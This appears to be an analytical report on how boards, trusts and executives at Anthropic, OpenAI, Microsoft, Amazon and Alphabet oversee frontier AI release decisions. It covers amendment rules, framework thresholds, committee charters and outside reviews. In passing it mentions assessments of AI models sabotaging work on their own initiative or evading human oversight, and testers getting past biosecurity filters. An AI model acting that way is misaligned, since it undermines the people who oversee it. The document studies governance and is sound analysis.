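Critics have questioned since 2024 whether the trust could survive a serious conflict with stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew attention to a statement by the trust's own lawyers, Morley and colleagues, that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Neither the lawyers nor Anthropic had said how large the supermajority had to be. If three or four big investors could reach it together, the trustees could elect the directors they wanted only as long as those investors tolerated their choices.

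The lawyers called this rule "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". The trustees choose their own successors and no electorate can remove them, so somebody ought to be able to intervene if they start to fill the board with friends, or with people who want to ruin the company. Anthropic added that an experimental structure is unlikely to be right the first time. It also recognised the danger of "end runs" around the trust when the stakes were high, so it made the required supermajority grow as the trust gained power.

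Most of the disagreement is therefore about how high the threshold should be. At 95%, stockholders could remove the trust only in an emergency that almost all of them recognised, while at 60% they could remove it the first time it deprived them of a profitable product. While the figure was secret, critics could not show that the trust was weak, and Anthropic was asking outsiders to believe that it wasn't.

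The lawyers had described two other ways to amend the trust, both with the trustees' agreement. The trustees could act with the stockholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. On those terms, the second option is no longer available, because the trust now has its majority. That is sensible, since the trustees could otherwise change their own powers with the consent of directors they had elected.

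AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause from an earlier version of Anthropic's charter. The clause required either separate majorities from several groups of stockholders, including 75% of the votes of most of the preferred stock, or 85% of all general votes, excluding the trust's own share and the non-voting preferred stock. The post called Anthropic's public description of the failsafe "odd and misleading" if it referred to this clause, but suggested that the failsafe might instead be in the trust agreement, which was then secret.

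That guess fits the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026. According to loops, the charter gave other stockholders no way to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock, which would end its special powers, required the trust's consent and supermajority votes from several classes of stock. Any way to dismantle the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement.

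Anthropic made that agreement public on 26 October 2026. Rijo lists the trust's and founders' agreements as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 among the 33 exhibits to the S-1, along with five charter and bylaw documents. The complaint about secrecy, which Bilanz had repeated four days earlier, no longer applies to the main document. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's power remains open to amendment. Stokel-Walker says the structure would be very hard to change because several parties would have to agree. Neither establishes whether the stockholders' failsafe survived the listing in its old form, or what percentage it requires. The amendment clause in exhibit 99.1 is the place to check, and any judgment that the trust is powerless or secure should start there.

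The new share classes have changed who could use such a failsafe. In 2024, critics worried about large investors such as Amazon and Google, but strategic partners now mainly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. The founders' votes now matter much more. Suppose, for illustration, that amending the trust required 85% of general votes and that the founders' 50.1% counted. All other stockholders together would have 49.9%, so they could not amend the trust over the founders' objection. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of everyone else's votes. At a 75% threshold, they would need about half.

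A failsafe on those terms would protect the trust from investors as long as the founders supported it. It would be less useful in a conflict between the trust and the founders, when a check on management matters most. Public stockholders angry about a costly delay might readily side with the founders. The rule would work differently if the agreement excluded the founders' share or required employees to consent through their Class E stock.

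Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone with no commitment to its mission. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. That is weak protection, because the balancing duty is so loose that the new holder could choose a majority of directors who reliably struck the balance in favour of profit.

Legal scholars have been interested in the structure but have not endorsed it as a solution. Frazier called it "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". In the podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Amendment rules are part of the answer, but the trustees must also be willing to use their power, and someone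 must be able to hold them to their purpose if they are not.

The critics' other concern was who can enforce the trust. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue a passive trustee, so its founding document has to name somebody else. In 2023 the lawyers wrote that Anthropic itself could enforce the trust, as could groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough. The 2024 post called this provision hard to interpret. The most natural reading is that those parties could ask a court to make the trustees follow the trust's purpose, but could not cast the trust's votes themselves. The company and its investors are the two groups the trust exists to check, and they have little reason to sue trustees for being too lenient with management. The lawyers did not mention any right for the public to enforce the trust.

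## Executive decisions and general board committees at Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet

At Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, managers decide whether to release a frontier model. None of the three companies' safety frameworks requires anyone to tell the directors first, and only Microsoft's mentions the board by name. Each board still has its ordinary authority over the company, so it could order a delay if it learned of a problem in time.

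### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists five AI abilities that could threaten national security or public safety. Microsoft has published thresholds for three of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; and advanced autonomy, meaning the ability to do expert work such as AI research unaided. It added the other two, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation, in February 2026 and is still working out how to test for them.

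Microsoft's staff first run general benchmarks, in areas such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, as an early warning. They do this during training, before release, and at least every six months. A model that performs at the frontier gets a deeper assessment, in which testers try to bring out everything it can do and rate each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. At Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, the model helped people with basic biology training get much further towards making a known pathogen. It would probably rate at least high on Microsoft's scale. Microsoft would then have to add safeguards and test again until the rating fell to medium or low. The company promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk enough.

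Staff send the results, with a recommendation, to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program" or their delegates. In the recommendation, staff must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release the model securely. The officers or delegates make the final decision and must also judge whether staff made an honest attempt to find out what the model can do. Microsoft's framework does not name the officers or limit how far down they can delegate, so the person who approves a model that testers first rated critical could be several levels below the chief executive.

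Microsoft has some internal checks. Experts independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside testers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* also describes a central process for verifying before release that the company has dealt with the risks. These checks make it harder for a product team to play down a bad result, but the staff who run them still work for management.

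Microsoft's framework mentions the board once, in a sentence that makes the framework subject to the company's usual governance procedures, "including independent internal audit and board oversight". Microsoft does not specify what the directors receive or when, and it describes no role for them in changing the framework. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews each update before the company adopts it, whereas Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy.

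Internal audit may be the more useful half of that phrase. Internal auditors could confirm, usually after the fact, that staff ran every required test and that an authorised person signed the approval. If they report directly to the board, as Schuett proposed for AI developers, directors can get information from someone other than the executives who approved the launch. But auditors are less likely to notice that a biology test was too easy, and the framework does not specify how often they review frontier models.

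Microsoft's board assigns responsible AI to a standing committee, the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, through the committee's charter. SHARE, a Canadian shareholder association, held this up as an example to Alphabet in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026). A charter keeps the subject on the agenda when directors change and lets shareholders see which directors to ask. But Microsoft's principles for responsible AI include fairness, inclusiveness and privacy as well as safety, and the committee, as its name indicates, also covers environmental, social and public policy matters.

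Overseeing a subject also doesn't by itself give a committee a vote on a product. Microsoft's framework gives executives the final decision, with no exception for this committee, and doesn't require them to send the committee a test report. If Larkfield worked this way, a delegate could approve the launch on 20 May, and the directors might not hear of the four successful attacks on the filters until a regular meeting in the summer.

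Microsoft's general governance framework provides for its board to make decisions independently of management, so the directors are entitled to overrule an executive's approval. On the scale of rights used here, they have the power any board has to halt a release, but the frontier framework gives them no right to be notified or consulted, and releases do not require their approval.

### Amazon

Amazon's framework does not mention the board of directors. Amazon published it for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and its staff were still using it in January 2026 to assess the Nova 2.0 Lite model (Krishna, Memelli et al., 2026).

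The framework has one threshold in each of three areas. A model crosses the first if its guidance would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the second if a moderately skilled attacker could use it to discover valuable new software flaws and automate their exploitation. It crosses the third if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. Staff first test the limits of what a model can do. If it has crossed a threshold, they add safeguards and test them.

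If a model crosses a threshold, the testing team must report it to Amazon's senior leadership, namely the senior vice-president in charge of the team developing the model, the Chief Security Officer, and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the plan for reducing the risk and approve the safeguards. They also read the results of the safeguard tests before making what Amazon calls a "go/no-go decision". The framework does not specify which leaders take part, whether they all have to agree, or whether the chief executive must be included.

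The senior vice-president runs the team that built the model and probably wants to release it. The Chief Security Officer has more reason to be cautious, and a lawyer may worry about liability, so the report at least reaches people with different concerns. Amazon also says that every software and AI project must pass a full security and safety review by a central security team. That team, which is part of management, therefore has a right of approval that the framework does not give any director.

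Whether anyone has to write the special report to senior leadership depends on how these executives interpret the test results. Larkfield's volunteers got much further towards making a pathogen but did not finish, so staff could reasonably conclude that the model would not let a non-expert "reliably" produce a weapon. In that case, they would still look at the results during the ordinary launch review, but nobody would have to write the report.

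Suppose instead that Larkfield's model had crossed the threshold. Amazon says protection would be adequate if, for example, it prevented "reliable elicitation" of a dangerous ability by malicious users. Larkfield's testers got past the filters in four of fifty attempts, or 8%, which an executive might call unreliable. But if each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker who tried twenty times would get through at least once about 81% of the time. Directors who saw both figures might well reject the executive's interpretation, but Amazon hasn't promised to show them either figure.

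Amazon's commitment to stop is also narrower than Microsoft's. Amazon promises not to deploy a model with inadequate safeguards, but it does not promise to pause development. This matters most for the third threshold, because a model that automates AI research could create serious risks inside the company before anyone proposes a launch.

Amazon's framework leaves out the board and gives it none of the rights on the scale, not even notification. The three recipients of a threshold report could keep it from the directors without breaking the framework. The directors may still hear about frontier risk from the chief executive. A board committee whose charter covered AI or security could also ask for a threshold report, but its authority to do so would come from the charter.

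The arrangement may soon matter more. eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) reports that Amazon is cutting back several of its Nova models to concentrate on a new frontier-model effort. If that effort succeeds, a model is more likely to cross a threshold, and Amazon's executives are more likely to face a decision they disagree on.

### Google DeepMind's framework and councils

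Alphabet's policy is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Version 3.1 is dated 17 April. The framework is built around critical capability levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A newer set of tracked capability levels covers harm that is significant but less than severe.

Google sets alert thresholds a little below the critical levels. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means stronger security and safeguards. If the model has reached the critical level, they must also write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google can release the model to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Models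 that could automate AI research or evade human oversight need the same approval before employees can use them for certain high-risk work, such as building the company's security systems.

This is an approval right, but Google does not say who holds it. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph, in which Google writes that it has clearly defined responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and procedures for escalating problems. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), by a member of GovAI's team writing in a personal capacity, welcomes the update but calls this section thin, noting that it doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

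Google used to be more specific. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), published in February 2025, named three bodies that might review and approve a response plan after a model reached an alert threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also check periodically how the company was applying the framework. But the framework listed the councils as examples joined by "and/or", so Google could choose among them or use another body.

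Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, had no separate governance section and referred to an "appropriate governance function" without naming it. Version 3.1 restored the section but not the names of the councils it had previously listed. The councils may still do the same work, but the framework no longer commits Google to using them.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months before version 3.1, names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. Google has not said whether this forum is the "governance function" that accepts the remaining risk, or whether it acts only after another group has accepted that risk.

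Councils and forums like these may have names similar to those of board committees, but they get their authority from management, which can reorganise them or stop using them. Their members are employees, who may have to refuse a launch that their own superiors want. A board committee gets its authority from the board, and the chief executive can't dismiss its members as directors. Employees do have practical advantages over directors, since they understand the tests and can meet the same afternoon. Larkfield's directors might take a week to arrange a meeting about the biology results, while a council of its engineers could order another test the next day.

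Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It advises both management and the board on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence. Its subjects include technical safety. The council's role resembles a consultation right, but its advice concerns long-term questions, and Google does not describe any duty to consult it before a release.

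The report doesn't identify the directors on the council, so it's unclear whether any of them are independent of the company. The ten people nominated to Alphabet's board in 2026 included its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, none of whom is independent.

### Alphabet's board committees

Until October 2025, Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee covered most kinds of risk. Alphabet now has an Audit Committee and a separate Risk and Compliance Committee. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), board chair John Hennessy described the change as a sign of the board's commitment to robust oversight and linked it to new issues raised by generative AI.

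According to SHARE's filing, the new committee instead came from the settlement of a lawsuit over competition law. Shareholders had sued the directors on the company's behalf, alleging that they had allowed systematic anticompetitive behaviour in advertising, search and Google's app store. To settle the case in 2025, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to divide oversight of risk between two committees. The new committee may still be useful for AI oversight.

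Under its charter, adopted on 22 October 2025, Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee assists the board with "many of the risks" facing the company, in particular legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The charter doesn't name AI. The committee must meet at least four times a year, keep minutes, and periodically review the main risks and what management is doing about them. All its members must be independent.

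The committee can investigate any matter brought to its attention, with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees, and can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Managers with authority over risk and compliance may contact it at any time. A senior safety manager who thought Google was about to release a dangerous model might therefore be able to reach independent directors without asking Pichai.

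The charter gives the committee no explicit power to stop a release. A final clause allows it to take other actions that it or the board considers "necessary or desirable" for its oversight. The committee might cite that clause in asking management to wait, but a power to assist the board is a weak basis for giving orders to the chief executive. It would be safer to recommend a delay to the full board, which chooses the chief executive under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*. The founders' extra votes largely determine who sits on that board.

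Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* doesn't mention AI either. The committee oversees the company's accounts, financial risks and internal audit, as well as the reliability and capacity of its infrastructure. Its chair must meet separately with the head of internal audit at least once a quarter. The charter doesn't require internal auditors to examine how Google DeepMind applies its framework, but if they did, these meetings would give directors a regular, private way to hear the results.

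Alphabet's board can give its committees the right to approve decisions, and it has done so in both charters. Every related-party transaction (a deal between the company and someone close to it, such as a director) needs the Audit Committee's approval, and changes to the code of conduct need the Risk and Compliance Committee's. Neither committee has a comparable right over a model that has reached a critical capability level.

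According to SHARE, Alphabet said in its 2026 proxy statement that AI oversight belongs to the full board, the two committees already described, and the committee responsible for pay and leadership development. Alphabet argues that AI affects many kinds of risk and that broadly worded charters let the committees be "nimble and flexible". SHARE replied that dividing oversight without mentioning AI in any charter makes it hard to hold anyone accountable.

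Alphabet is right that AI would not fit neatly into one committee. A chatbot that harms a child raises different questions from a model that helps someone make a pathogen. However, the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter excludes risks that the full board or another committee oversees directly. If the full board oversees AI, the committee could reasonably leave a dangerous test result to the board, while the other directors assume the committee is handling it. Naming one committee to receive such results would prevent this misunderstanding, and other committees could still discuss AI.

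The two committees are also less separate than they look, because they have the same three members. Roger Ferguson, who chairs both, is chief investment officer of Red Cell Partners. Martin Chávez is a partner at the investment firm Sixth Street, and Robin Washington is president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce. All three are well qualified to question a company's finances. The director whose background is most obviously relevant to a biological weapons test, the Caltech biochemist Frances Arnold, is on neither committee, although any Alphabet director may attend their meetings.

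### How the three arrangements compare

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides under the framework | Executive officers or their delegates | Senior leadership | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Board in the framework | One reference to "board oversight" | Not mentioned | Not named |
| Board's stated role in AI | A committee whose charter covers responsible AI | None in the framework | Full board and three committees |
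| Directors' notice of a dangerous result | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, but the risk committee can demand information |
| Directors' consent to a release | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Alphabet's directors have the best documented means of getting information, and Microsoft has said most clearly which directors should ask for it. Amazon is the most specific about who receives a dangerous test result, and all of those recipients are in management. The three boards have similar authority over a release because each can instruct the chief executive. They differ mainly in how likely their directors are to learn of an issue to discuss.

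All three companies also allow managers to take other developers' models into account. Microsoft considers how much dangerous capability a model adds to what is already available, including from models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon's weapons and cyberattack thresholds cover only help beyond what people can get from public research and existing tools. Google reasons that if a similarly capable public model has few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security than it normally recommends if comparable models are no better protected.

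At Anthropic, both the board and the trust must approve any decision to go ahead in which this kind of reasoning plays a major role. Under the frameworks of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, managers could rely on such reasoning without telling a director.

### General and special committees

General board committees at large listed companies can have resources that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is not publicly known to have. Alphabet's risk committee has a written right to hire experts and search the company's records, and Alphabet's Audit Committee can draw on a permanent internal audit department. OpenAI's nonprofit had no full-time staff of its own until March 2026. Every member of Alphabet's risk committee must also be independent, while OpenAI's agreement with California doesn't require this of every SSC member.

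Listed companies also have to describe their main risks to investors, and Alphabet's risk committee reviews those descriptions. In its annual report for 2025, as SHARE quotes it, Alphabet warned that unintended uses of its AI could harm human rights, privacy and employment, and that the resulting claims or regulation could damage its business. A director who has reviewed that warning can't easily claim later that nobody raised the subject. But the warning is about AI in general and about Alphabet's own losses. If a disaster mostly hurt people with no claim against the company, it could affect Alphabet's accounts much less than it affected the public.

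In the competition lawsuit, directors of a large company faced a costly claim over their alleged failure to oversee it, and the settlement produced a new committee and a large compliance budget. But the old committee's charter already covered competition, legal and regulatory risk, according to a shareholder resolution reproduced by ICCR (2023), a coalition of investors. If the allegations were even partly true, including these risks in a general committee's charter had not been enough to ensure proper oversight.

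The main objection to relying on general committees is that frontier AI has to compete with other subjects for the directors' time. The same list also included finance, operations, data privacy and security, compliance, civil and human rights, sustainability and reputation. Suppose a committee with ten subjects holds four three-hour meetings a year and divides its time equally. Frontier AI would get 72 minutes a year, in which the directors would have to understand every important model the company released. They can give urgent subjects more time, but a discussion of a 1% chance of a catastrophe next year is easier to postpone than a problem that already has a cost and a deadline. In 2025, for example, the European Union fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion over data privacy.

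Timing is also a problem. Larkfield's directors had twelve days between the memo of 20 May and the launch. A committee that meets quarterly has only about a 13% chance of having a scheduled meeting in a period that short. Its chair can call a special meeting, but that again depends on someone telling the chair that the matter can't wait.

A company's size affects the decision in two opposite ways. If Larkfield were a division of a company with annual revenue of $400 billion, a six-week delay costing $200 million would take 0.05% of the year's revenue, so the directors could order it without endangering the company. At a start-up, the same sum might be a third of the year's revenue, and the directors would be under great pressure to launch. But the start-up's directors would certainly hear about the decision, while at the large company it might be too small to reach the board.

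Large companies also face commercial pressure. SHARE notes that Alphabet's capital spending rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025, mostly for technical infrastructure. Directors who supported spending on that scale will want the company's AI products to succeed. Alphabet has no rule requiring its directors to set revenue aside when they consider a release, as SSC members must.

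The general committees probably have better access to people and documents, but the SSC has a much clearer reason to use the access it gets. Its single subject helps members build knowledge from one model to the next. It also makes a failure to discuss a dangerous model easier to notice, because safety is the committee's only job, while a general committee may have spent the quarter on other important matters.

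A special committee does not necessarily have much power, however. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has no publicly known authority over releases. OpenAI's SSC is stronger because it can halt releases, a power recorded in the company's agreement with California. Most large companies seem to prefer general committees. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis, cited by SHARE, found in 2026 that 63% of S&P 100 companies had assigned AI to a specific committee, most often the audit or technology committee.

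A board could give such a committee the SSC's power by writing it into the committee's charter. Alphabet's board, for example, could require Google DeepMind to send the Risk and Compliance Committee the safety case for any model that reaches a critical capability level, perhaps ten working days before release. The board could also let the committee delay the release. Few models would qualify, so the rule wouldn't take much of the committee's time. The directors would need technical advisers, whom the committee can already hire at Alphabet's expense.

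## What outsiders can see of a board's part in a release

Directors can read every safety report on a model without anyone outside the company knowing. A company can therefore give its board more information without telling the public any more about what the board does. To judge a board's part in a release, an outsider would want to know whether and when management told the directors about it, whether they voted, whether anyone objected or set a condition, and who signed the approval.

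### Three recent releases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Google's comparable model is Gemini 4. Company policies show who was supposed to decide on each release, but that is weaker evidence than a record of what happened. "Not established" in the table means the answer could be yes or no.

| Question | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 |
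|---|---|---|---|
| Was the board or a committee told? | Not established. OpenAI has promised the SSC briefings on tests for major releases | Not established. Risk Reports go to the board and trust, but the analysis of a single model need not | Not established. Google's framework does not require it |
| Before or after launch? | Not established. The framework sets no deadline | Not established. Risk Reports go to directors after the decision | Not established |
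| Did it vote? | Not established. The SSC's approval right is in an unpublished contract | Not established. The policy requires a vote only if marginal risk played a major role | Not established. Google's framework requires no vote by directors |
| Were there conditions or dissent? | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Who signed off? | By policy, the chief executive or his designee | By policy, the chief executive and the RSO | By Google's general account, the Launch Review forum |

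OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and High for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Unless OpenAI had adopted a safeguard standard for Critical models by then, someone again had to judge which safeguards were enough.

The launch posts are mainly about what the models can do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) each have a section on safety and alignment, but neither has a separate heading for the approval of the release. The system card, a longer technical report that accompanies a model, is the more natural place to record that approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) already has a change log and sections on the model's use inside the company and its preparedness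 assessment, so a dated note on the Safety and Security Committee's review would fit easily.

Companies also tend to use "we" when they report risk decisions. In the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Directors ought to hear about such a change, but readers can't tell from "we now assess" whether the whole board or two employees made the assessment.

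The public can sometimes see more of the evidence behind a release than of how the decision was made. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards. In one exercise with Mythos, 13 of 16 people working on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, though no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what higher number would have crossed it. Directors would need to know that number before the test, because afterwards management can describe almost any result as a modest improvement.

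SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a dated record can establish. SecureBio, which tests models for biological misuse, got access on 26 October and gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. When testers switched off the separate filters around the model, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on Friday 13 November, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday.

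Readers can therefore see that the objection came first, then the change, then the launch. OpenAI might have found the weakness itself that week, and versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. This sequence is still much stronger evidence of influence than a statement that the company consulted experts. If the SSC's members waited for SecureBio's final report, they had one full working day to read it before the launch. Otherwise, they relied on preliminary findings or did not use SecureBio's work.

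### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments

METR has published a series of reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments. The early reviews were about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative.

| Published | Subject | What METR worked from |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, with other material |
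| March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, with other material |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February Risk Report | Additional non-public material |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August Risk Report | The internal report alone |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August Risk Report | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data |

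The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of the Opus 4.6 report and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second. METR's May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was harsher. METR concluded that the February Risk Report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. It again expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

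Under Anthropic's policy, the directors and trustees were also supposed to get the February report. They may have noticed the same gap and asked management to fix it, or they may have learned of it from METR. An outsider couldn't tell which without seeing the questions they asked.

The terms of the reviews have varied. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion while Anthropic was reviewing their text. They describe their work as relatively lightweight. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free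 to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The August report shows how much the missing evidence matters. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). There it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed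 the company's early warning threshold.

The directors and trustees should have known how close the call was, because management has to send them the Risk Report and its internal comments. Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress can make an outside review compulsory when a report is heavily redacted. So when management decided that research had not yet doubled in speed, it was also helping to decide whether it had to submit to a review.

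The trust could have requested a review in any case, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that it had not. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the trustees should at least request one next time. The trustees may have known that METR was already at work, and if METR's reviews fall under the policy's clause on outside reviewers, they had to approve the choice of METR. Still, this is one of the few cases in which outsiders know whether an oversight body used a specific power.

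Published reviews also arrive late for anyone trying to follow a release. METR's November review appeared 113 days after 15 July. By then Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1, and it released Fable 5.2 four days later. METR may have given Anthropic its findings sooner, but anyone relying on the published version was reading about models that were nearly two releases old.

All these reviews examine the company's evidence about its models. Finding out what the directors did with that evidence would require a review of the company's procedures. Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to do this. The reviewer could compare when management approved a Risk Report with when the board and trust received it. In a marginal risk case, the reviewer could check that the board and trust had both approved it.

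In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. It reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. None of the four shortcomings it listed concerned the board. Since Anthropic disclosed a three-day delay in testing, it could presumably also disclose how many days its directors waited for a report.

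### Policy changes, filings and the public benefit report

Anthropic's policy itself contains one significant sign of its directors' involvement. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying the new version would better track the danger it was worried about. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the change. In the report, according to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give such people significant help but judged that they did not meet the new threshold.

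Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy. If the company followed its own rules, the directors agreed to replace a threshold that its models might otherwise have crossed. There may have been a good reason, since a model that speeds up an expert's work is less dangerous than one that replaces the expert. But outsiders would want to know whether management told the directors how close the models were to the old threshold when it asked for the change.

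Other documents give more information about what a board may do than about what it did. A committee's charter sets out its powers. A proxy statement, which a listed company sends to shareholders before a meeting, can describe how the board divides its work. Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement, for example, names the committees that share AI oversight, but it covers a whole year's work too generally for readers to connect it to one model.

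Anthropic's share filing made it much clearer who holds power at the company. Mowshowitz concluded from it that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust's survival in a dispute with management could depend on the employees, who might well support the chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

Anthropic also plans to publish a report every year on how it serves the public, twice as often as Delaware law requires. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei wrote that the company owes the public "an honest accounting" of its work. The report ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust. The trustees could use this section each year to tell the public how often they met, whether they asked for a review, and what they did when they disagreed with management. But a yearly report is too infrequent to follow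 individual models, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 about two months apart.

### Grading boards from documents

The framework scores by Stelling and colleagues are the most direct published comparison of what companies promise their boards. OpenAI scored 90% for oversight by a board risk committee, far above the other four companies. That score reflects the SSC's place in OpenAI's framework.

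OpenAI can have that score even though almost every entry in a column of the release table is "not established". The score measures whether OpenAI has promised that a committee will oversee risk, not whether the committee read the Safeguards Report for GPT-6.2 Astra. A company could raise or lower its score by adding or deleting a paragraph in its framework, even if its committee's meetings stayed the same.

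Scores also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues published theirs in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Under the new policy, the board and trust have a right of approval in marginal risk cases but are notified later than before in ordinary ones. A new score might be higher for the first change and lower for the second, and a single percentage would not show both.

One way to avoid claiming too much is to assess only the documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability. It did not set out to evaluate the models.

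Assessors could treat board oversight in the same way, using the five questions in the release table. A company would get credit for answering a question, whatever the answer, so even a potentially embarrassing one such as "Management did not tell the board" would score better than silence. Assessors could grade the quality of the oversight separately, but they would need interviews or access to board papers to do so.

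### What confidentiality protects

Companies have good reasons to keep board discussions private. A director who expects her words to be published may stop asking naive questions, or may object mainly to protect her reputation. Employees may brief the board less candidly if their doubts could become public. A recorded objection is also useful to anyone who later sues the company, so directors might stop putting dissent in writing if a rule made all of it public.

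The papers themselves can be dangerous, because a report on successful attacks on a model's filters may contain instructions for another. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Removing it protects Anthropic's business, but there is also a safety argument for doing so if faster progress by less careful companies would increase the risk to everyone.

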